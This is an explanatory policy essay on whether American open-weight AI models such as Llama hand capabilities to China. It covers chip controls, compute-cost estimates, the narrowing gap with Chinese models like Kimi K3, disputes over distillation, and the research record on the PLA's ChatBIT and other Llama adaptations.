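# The argument that open-weight US models hand capabilities to China

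## The case that open US models help China catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Since 2023, some American politicians, investors and security analysts have argued that US companies that release strong open-weight models give China capabilities that Washington is trying to deny it. Washington's main tool is its chip controls, which since October 2022 have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Most of the dispute has concerned Meta's Llama models.

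The argument dates from a time when the best open-weight models were American, but most of the best ones no longer are. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open models, all of them Chinese. An American release helps China only if it adds to what Chinese users could already do or obtain, and this marginal uplift was presumably much larger in 2023 than it is now.

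### What a company gives away when it publishes weights

A language model is in effect a very large formula that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024 and long since overtaken by newer models, has 405 billion of them. In training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how far off each prediction was, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens, followed by a second stage that taught the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests.

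Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, specialised set of data, such as medical records or military reports. Running a model, by contrast, doesn't change its weights, and the computer only uses them to calculate an answer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's. Customers use the model through those servers, so the developer can watch for abuse or cut a customer off. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

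A developer cannot take back model weights once they are public. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, complained in a June 2023 letter that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). BitTorrent is a file-sharing network in which users pass copies to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. A company can stop hosting its weights and decline to publish the next version, but every existing copy still works. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the fact that developers lose control of their models when they publish the weights.

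### The argument, premise by premise

Its supporters seldom lay the argument out in full. Put together from what they have said, it runs like this:

1. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, takes scarce chips and a great deal of money.
2. The weights hold the result of that spending, so whoever has them has the capability without paying for the training.
3. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, in China as elsewhere.
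4. The licence that comes with the weights does not bind a foreign military in practice.
5. Publishing the weights therefore undercuts the chip controls, because China receives the product of chips it could not buy.

Llama 3.1 405B fits the first premise well. Meta trained it on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules barred from sale to China. It fits the second fairly well too, because for a few months this free model came close to the best paid ones. On MMLU, a broad test of multiple-choice exam questions, the Llama Team reported 87.3% for the model, against 85.1% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 89.1% for the newer GPT-4o.

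However, the weights alone do not give a lab the training data, engineers or cluster it would need to train a better successor from scratch. The Llama Team did share some of its know-how with this release by publishing the proportions of its data mix and a detailed account of how it divided the work among thousands of chips.

The fourth premise draws most on the work of Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. His *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, published on 1 November 2024, described Chinese-language papers in which researchers tied to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had adapted Llama for uses including a military chatbot named ChatBIT. Meta's licence forbade military use. Cheung argued that the episode showed the weakness of "a trust-based approach to releasing technology" and called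 the licence restrictions "paper tigers". He seems right about the licence, since to enforce it Meta would have to learn of the breach and then find a court with power over the PLA. Cheung grants that open models speed up innovation and asks only for stronger, "balanced" oversight, but he doesn't explain how oversight would control a file that is already on a Chinese server.

The argument also depends on the premise that China could not have got something as good elsewhere, which supporters tend to leave out. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an early 2025 article against such controls, argues that the added risk depends on whether such alternatives exist and on who the recipient is, since a state may already have strong models of its own where a small group has none.

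### Two claims about who benefits

"China" covers two different recipients here, and the evidence about one says little about the other.

One claim is that open-weight American models help Chinese AI companies catch up with their American competitors. The Chinese companies already have skilled researchers and a fair number of chips, so for the claim to hold, Meta's Llama would have to save them time they could not otherwise save. It could give them a model to build on, a method to copy, or outputs to train their own models on, which is called distillation. Meta used the 405B version of Llama to improve its smaller models, and anyone with the weights could do something similar without asking Meta.

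The other claim is that open US models give the PLA useful military tools. This can be true even if Llama did nothing for China's leading labs, because a model that summarises intelligence reports only has to be good enough for the job, and an old model may be. But Chinese open models weaken this claim most directly, since a military that needs only an adequate model can use a domestic one.

### A rough estimate: what the download saves

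The saving can be put in numbers. What follows is a rough estimate, and only the orders of magnitude matter.

A standard rule puts training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at 6 × parameters × tokens, where "parameters" is another word for weights. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. For the original training of Llama 3.1 405B this gives

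6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which matches the figure Meta published. Now suppose that a Chinese institute fine-tunes every weight on 100 million tokens of its own material, roughly the text of several hundred books:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

The fine-tuning took some 150,000 times less computation than the original training. At the speed the Llama Team reported for its largest run, about 400 trillion operations per second on each chip, the original training would take some 26 million chip-hours and the fine-tuning about 170. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour (an assumed price), the training would cost around $50 million and the fine-tuning around $340. The training figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the true gap is wider.

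Running a model takes memory as well as arithmetic. For the model to run at a useful speed, the chips must hold all its weights in memory at once. Each of Meta's training servers had eight 80 GB H100s, or 640 GB in all. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the 405B model takes up 810 GB, so it does not fit on one of these servers.

| Model size | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
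| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | about 203 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |

Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the machine must also store a correction for each weight and a record of past corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, which for this model means about 6,500 GB, or the memory of more than 80 H100s. The $340 job therefore needs a cluster, but only for a few hours.

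Two techniques that Cheung found in the Chinese papers reduce the requirement. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, as in the right-hand columns of the table, at some loss of quality. At 8 bits per weight, the largest model fits on one server.

The fifth premise is half right. Publishing a model's weights spares Chinese developers the computation needed to train it, but not the computation needed to run it, which grows with the number of users. The 405B model performs roughly 800 billion operations for each token it produces, so a company that serves millions of people needs many chips even if someone else trained the model. Chip export controls still constrain such a company, but they matter much less to a military research group that wants one specialised assistant. ChatBIT,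 for example, was built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama, which is small enough to run on a single good graphics card.

### The argument in public life

On 2 March 2024, during a quarrel on X, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla asked fellow investor Marc Andreessen whether he would "open source the manhattan project", the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Khosla added that AI was the more serious matter for national security, because "We are in a tech economic war with China". *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) notes that Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so Khosla stood to gain from limits on free competitors, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it.

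Andreessen answered by taking the Manhattan Project comparison literally. The project had security vetting and armed guards, whereas American AI labs had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was already downloading their work every night. He explained in a later post that this was a reduction to absurdity, but it still raises a real objection, because closed weights deny China little if China can steal them. How much this weakens Khosla's case depends on how hard the weights are to steal. Theft takes effort and may fail, unlike downloading published weights, which requires no skill and carries no risk.

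Khosla later narrowed his objection. In an October 2024 interview with Albergotti (2024), *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, he opposed the open release of state-of-the-art models, "but only state-of-the-art models". Most open releases would be acceptable under this version of the argument because they trail the best closed models.

The November 2024 reports about the PLA strengthened the argument in Congress. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for a law that could have restricted open releases to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, which opposes him. Hawley, whose 2023 letter had warned of misuse in general terms, introduced a bill in early 2025 to cut AI ties with China altogether.

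Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified at a Senate hearing chaired by Senator Josh Hawley on 9 April 2025. In her written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) stated that Meta's Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek", the Chinese lab whose R1 model had startled policymakers in Washington that January. She also drew "a straight line" from briefings that Meta had given Chinese officials since 2015 to the reports of military models built on Llama.

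Her evidence for either claim is thin. When Hawley asked about DeepSeek, she replied that it had "been widely reported" that its model was partly based on Llama, according to the hearing record in Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*. She gave Senator Chuck Grassley much the same answer about weapons. She had left the company in 2017, more than five years before the first Llama came out, so she could not have seen any of this from the inside. The straight line is also doubtful because nobody needs a briefing from Meta to download a public file. She could speak first-hand about Meta's eagerness to enter the Chinese market, and she offered the committee documents on that.

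Meta rejected the testimony. The Hill's *Hawley calls on Zuckerberg to appear before Congress following whistleblower testimony* quotes its spokesperson Ryan Daniels as saying "we do not operate our services in China today", which does not address the charge about Llama. Meta had responded to that charge some months earlier, after the reports about the PLA. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) recalls that the company pointed to China's own heavy investment in AI and to the many open models available from both countries. Meta was in effect denying that Llama added much to what China already had, without disputing the reported use.

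Senator Josh Hawley continued his criticism of Meta in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dated 16 July 2026, which his office published in *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026). He wrote that, by Wynn-Williams's testimony, Meta had helped China develop models that its military uses, "in an effort to promote Meta's models". Her testimony was more tentative in the transcript, where she remarked that a strong Chinese rival could be useful to a company presenting itself as the American open option. The letter's demands concern Meta's legal pursuit of Wynn-Williams, and none would stop a future model release.

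Others in Congress now favor promoting American open models. A bill to do so was advancing in September 2026, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The report still reflects the fear that American capability leaks to China, and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted from American models". But such extraction doesn't require published weights, because it can use the answers a closed model gives to its customers.

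## The case that holding back US models denies China little

Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known answer to this argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter published on 23 July 2024, the same day as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He wrote that closing American models to keep them from China would not work and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies guard their secrets badly. If all models were closed, he expected a few big companies and the adversaries to have the best ones, while universities and small businesses went without. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its business doesn't depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little.

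In 2024 this argument relied heavily on the claim that China could steal withheld models, because no Chinese developer had yet published anything as strong as Llama 3.1 405B. By 2025 Chinese developers were publishing strong models of their own, so the argument no longer depended on theft. Zuckerberg also grew more guarded about open releases. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, quotes him as saying that Meta may need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", though his stated worry was the danger of superintelligence, not China.

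### What a release adds

A Chinese company or military institute that wants a capable model has several ways to get one without a new American release. It can build one, download one that somebody else has published, distil one from another model's answers, or steal one. The marginal uplift of a release is whatever it adds to the best of these:

marginal uplift = released model − best of (built, downloaded, distilled, stolen), or zero if the result is negative

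The alternatives are not equally good, and a distilled model usually falls short of its teacher. The formula also treats capability as one number, although a model that is weaker overall can be better at a particular job. A leading Chinese lab may have unpublished models better than anything it has released, while a small military institute may have only what it can download.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi

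The comparison began to change in December 2024, when DeepSeek published its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule used above for Llama, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 still beat the Llama model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. But it was well short of the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the gap, matches it with Claude 3 Opus, a closed model nearly ten months older.

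DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it came much closer to the best American models. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in a wide range of sizes that April. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of important open-weight models. It lists eleven releases after Llama 3.1, and all are Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025.

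On 16 July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot said it was competitive with Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model from the American company Anthropic (Gordon, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Within a day K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), a first for a Chinese model (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

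In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that is broader than a single leaderboard. For each open model, he measures the time between the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
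| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

On this index, K3 matched the American models from April but not Fable 5, which came out in June. Zuckerberg's argument was weakest when he wrote his letter (the first row), because Meta was then giving away a model about ten weeks behind the frontier and China had no open equivalent.

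### The strongest American open models

At the end of 2026, the strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December. Raschka scores it at 323, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public. Closed American models reached Ergo's level about three months before they reached Kimi's.

The results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo support the same conclusion. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of nine public tests. The table shows five of these tests, and higher scores are better.

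| Test | Ergo (US) | Muse Spark Open (US) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM 5.3 (China) | Fable 5.2 (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 70.2 |
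| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 49.7 | 3.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 76.4 |

The first three tests cover coding, the fourth covers scientific work and the last covers professional tasks. Anyone who can download GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would have no reason to choose Meta's Muse Spark Open or Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Amazon ran many of these tests itself, but it had no reason to inflate Kimi's scores. Ergo leads all the open models on three further tests that Amazon built from its own business tasks, but outsiders can't check those, and a company's model may well suit that company's work.

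Ergo has some value to a Chinese user. On one of the internal tests it took 14.3 minutes per task, compared with 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and cost about 10 per cent less. A country short of chips has reason to value a model that does more with the same hardware. But this benefit is modest compared with what Llama 3.1 offered in 2024.

### What a frontier release would hand over

On the same numbers, the result is very different for the best closed models. Fable 5.2 stands 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's scale, and American companies had passed Kimi's level 93 days before 3 December. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2 now, Chinese developers would gain roughly three months by this measure.

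Other measurements give similar or larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate, though it comes from only eight benchmarks.

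Cyberattack skill matters more to a military than most of what these indexes cover. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured it directly in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the second, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

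AISI had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. Its testers did not try to get the most out of the open models, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI has seen. The estimate does not show how soon open models will repeat those jumps. AISI had also not yet tested Kimi K3.

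All these lags measure how long ago American companies reached a given level, not how long a Chinese company will need to reach the next one. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese AI founders, who are among the people best placed to judge, think China is further behind than the indexes suggest. They put the lag at roughly two years because of the country's shortage of computing power. The gap is also wider on hard tasks than on average. In Amazon's results, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench Science, and 72.6 to Kimi's 13.1 on an internal test of very long tasks.

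The case against holding models back therefore works for Ergo and for anything weaker than Kimi, but not for Fable 5.2. Khosla later made nearly the same distinction, saying that only state-of-the-art models should stay closed. Zuckerberg does not make this distinction in his letter.

### Distillation, and the quarrel over Kimi K3

Chinese labs can still distil US models whose weights are closed. To distil a stronger model, a lab sends it a large set of prompts, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce the rest. This need not cost much. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $50 per million tokens.

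A lab that had the stronger model's weights could see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which provides more training information than the finished text alone. It also wouldn't need an account that the developer could close. Keeping weights closed therefore makes distillation slower and riskier but doesn't prevent it.

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). The post as quoted there gives no evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in a statement translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson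 Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the denial is less reassuring when the ministry also describes distillation as widespread in China.

Nathan Lambert argued that the timing counts against the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, and the dates largely support him. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot released K3, and nobody trains a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only near the end of training, in fine-tuning. That would have been quick enough, and it can noticeably improve a model's coding, but it cannot account for most of what K3 can do. The timing does not rule out the broader charge that Moonshot distilled earlier American models.

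Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed a joint letter against a ban on open weights, and OpenAI joined them days later, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. They asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, since every major lab uses the technique. Some signatories also profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. The administration treated open weights and distillation as separate issues. It backed open-weight models in the same week that it accused Moonshot, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

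The affair supports both sides of the larger argument. If the accusation is true, China obtained American capability from a model whose weights were unpublished, and closing Llama or Ergo would not have prevented that. But it would also mean that part of the strength of Chinese models comes from American ones. American releases look harmless when China has strong models of its own, and the strength of those models would then depend on how well American companies police their customers.

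### The influence argument

Many opponents of restriction worry more about what the United States would lose than about what China gains. They argue that if American companies stop publishing weights, developers elsewhere will build on Chinese models, and China will gain influence by supplying technology they depend on. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the single greatest potential threat to US leadership in AI.

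Adoption figures give supporters of open US models reason to worry. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Alibaba's Qwen had become the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Users had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, versions they had fine-tuned or otherwise altered. Luong describes a loop in which low prices and free weights attract users, whose use leads to improvements that attract more users. But the number of derivatives is a loose measure of influence, because a student's experiment counts as much as a model that runs a bank's customer service.

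Price is part of the attraction. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model also made less progress. Control is another part, because a government that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't need a foreign company's permission to keep using it. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected growing calls for "AI sovereignty" to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

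It is less obvious how free weights give China influence, because a downloaded file works whether or not its maker approves. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia's government needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it could not do without. On this view, countries adopt the weights first and then come to depend on the chips, cloud services and engineers that follow. That seems right, but it also means that a country could run Qwen on American chips in a European data centre and depend very little on China.

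Even if the influence argument is entirely correct, market share is a separate question from capability transfer. The number of developers in Kenya or Brazil who use Qwen doesn't affect whether the PLA would benefit from the weights of Fable 5.2. The goals of winning developers and withholding capabilities from China also conflict. To win developers back from Kimi, an American company would ideally publish a better model, which is the kind of release that would help China. A model only as good as Kimi would give away little and could still compete on speed, price or trust, as Amazon is trying to do with Ergo.

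### If Beijing closes its models

Much of this case assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best work. Beijing has reasons to want them to. Cheung and Wang see its support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power. They say it also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source.

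His officials had already been discussing limits. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Reuters reported nine days before the speech that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites and apps. The draft also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports and does not restrict anything already public. CNAS responded that month with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, and the answer to that question is uncertain. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration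 for releasing models openly, according to a social media account tied to state television cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Chinese companies may also close their models without an order from Beijing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds it uncertain whether they can keep making money from free weights. But one company closing its models would change little while others still publish theirs, and CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models.

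If Chinese developers generally turned to closed models, there would be less reason to fear that the world will build on Chinese models, and American companies would have an opening. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) urges them to take it. China would still have the models, however. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to confine the most sensitive ones to domestic use, where the PLA could presumably still get them. Chinese users without such access would lose out, including smaller companies and research institutes that now download Kimi. They would keep their existing copies, but these would become outdated, and after a year or so an American open model could again be the best one available to them.

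## What Chinese labs and the military took from Llama

ChatBIT is the best-known evidence that the Chinese military has gained from American open-weight models. Reuters and Cheung reported on it on 1 November 2024. A week later, the House Select Committee on the CCP described it in a press release (*Moolenaar*, 2024) as a platform that supports the PLA with real-time intelligence and decision-making, though the research itself was more modest.

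### The ChatBIT paper

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a seven-page article in a Chinese defence journal, presented ChatBIT. Three of the six authors, including the first, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one worked at Minzu University. The other two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research body. The PLA therefore took part in the work but did not obviously commission it, since the only grant listed came from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

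The team wanted a chatbot for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news and websites. Existing models invented too many facts for this work. The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them.

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used the first version of Llama, since they name "LLaMA-13B" themselves. Other accounts differ. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story, has "Llama 2 13B", while OODA Loop's piece of the same title has the same sentence with "Llama 13B". Cheung also writes Llama 2, but the details he adds, one trillion training tokens and a paper from February 2023, belong to the first LLaMA.

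ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to researchers who applied. The ChatBIT team must have obtained either an approved copy or a leaked one. The most famous example used to argue against open releases therefore involves a model that Meta had tried to restrict.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models train on. The comparison is misleading because LLaMA had already had that training, and the records were only for fine-tuning. Vicuna-13B's developers had fine-tuned the same LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations for about $300, and Zhang and colleagues chose that chatbot to compare their model with.

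### What the scores measured

Zhang and colleagues compared the two chatbots on military questions using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. BLEU starts from the model's answer. It takes the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference (p₁), then the same share for runs of two, three and four words, and combines them:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

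The brevity penalty lowers the score of an answer shorter than the reference. ROUGE, in its basic form, measures how much of the reference the model reproduced. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

Neither score checks facts. Suppose the reference answer is "the laboratory studies drones and radar":

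| Model's answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "the laboratory studies radar" (true but incomplete) | 67 | 40 |
| "the laboratory studies tanks and radar" (partly false) | 83 | 60 |

The partly false answer wins on both.

Zhang and colleagues reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L, and concluded that it gives more accurate and reliable information. But a model trained on military dialogues will tend to sound more like a military reference answer whether or not it is right, and even with that advantage ChatBIT's lead was small. Cheung describes two more persuasive answers. ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly while Vicuna got it wrong, and ChatBIT explained a technical term for evaluating weapons more fully than Vicuna did.

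The comparison also cannot show that the team needed Llama. Both chatbots started from LLaMA-13B, so any difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. To find out what Llama contributed, the researchers would have had to fine-tune a Chinese model on the same records.

Many accounts add that ChatBIT outperformed models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. That figure is a garbled version of a claim about Vicuna. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), reports more than 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT, a weaker system than GPT-4. GPT-4 graded both models' answers to 80 questions, marking each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total of 638 was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". The marks also depended on which model Vicuna was compared with, since its total on the same questions rose to 694 when GPT-4 compared it with plain LLaMA.

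There is also no evidence that the PLA deployed ChatBIT. According to Dawn, the researchers did not say whether it had entered service, and they described strategic planning and command decision-making as uses to explore in the future.

### Jamming, simulated troops and police reports

Cheung found three other uses of Llama in Chinese papers. Only one had a measured result, and it came from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned maker of military aircraft. Its researchers simulated an aircraft that protects itself by jamming enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and a second program, which learned by trial and error, adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. The combination raised reward scores, which the simulation gives for each action, by about 25 to 31 per cent. The gain therefore shows better performance by the researchers' own rules. Nobody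 tested the system on a real aircraft or against a real radar.

Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, proposed using Llama 2 with computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles that armies use in training. The model would plan for these forces and write varied behaviour for them, so that they would react to terrain and enemy movements. Cheung describes the design and its hoped-for benefits but reports no measured improvement in training.

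The third case concerns police in the city of Yueqing, Zhejiang province, where researchers were studying whether a Llama-based model could extract information from reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type. Cheung's article calls such models "effective" for predictive policing, but the tasks it lists are mostly paperwork, and it gives no test results.

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes an October 2024 patent application in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed using small Llama models to process satellite images. Patent applicants have good reason to make an invention sound useful, and an application does not show that anyone built or adopted it.

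### Meta's reply

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant.

On 4 November, three days after the reports, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) lists the first uses. Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer doubts that the announcement was a reaction to ChatBIT, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days.

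Meta was now promoting Llama for military planning in America while dismissing its use in China as irrelevant. These positions are compatible if the Americans were using newer and larger versions, but the PLA could download those too. Meta's argument that China had its own models was a better defence.

### What Chinese labs copied and what they built on

Chinese AI companies used Llama's design far more than its weights. A model's design, or architecture, is the number of layers in the network, how they connect and what calculation each one performs. Meta described Llama's design in papers that it could have published without releasing the weights.

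01.AI, a Beijing start-up, used Llama's architecture for its Yi-34B model in November 2023. It had renamed a few components, which caused a small scandal when developers noticed, and it agreed to restore the original names. But 01.AI trained Yi's weights from scratch. DeepSeek also trained its first general-purpose language models from scratch, using a design that largely followed Llama's. It trained the larger one, with 67 billion weights, on two trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 8 × 10²³ operations, and copying Llama's design did not reduce that number.

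Llama's design was still useful to the labs because they knew it would work, and software written for Llama would run their models with few changes. But Llama's architecture combined published ideas, some of them Chinese. Its method of tracking word order came from researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen. DeepSeek moved to a substantially different architecture in 2024, before it built V3 and R1, the models that alarmed Washington. Wynn-Williams's claim that Llama contributed significantly to DeepSeek is therefore fair for the company's early designs but weak for V3 and R1.

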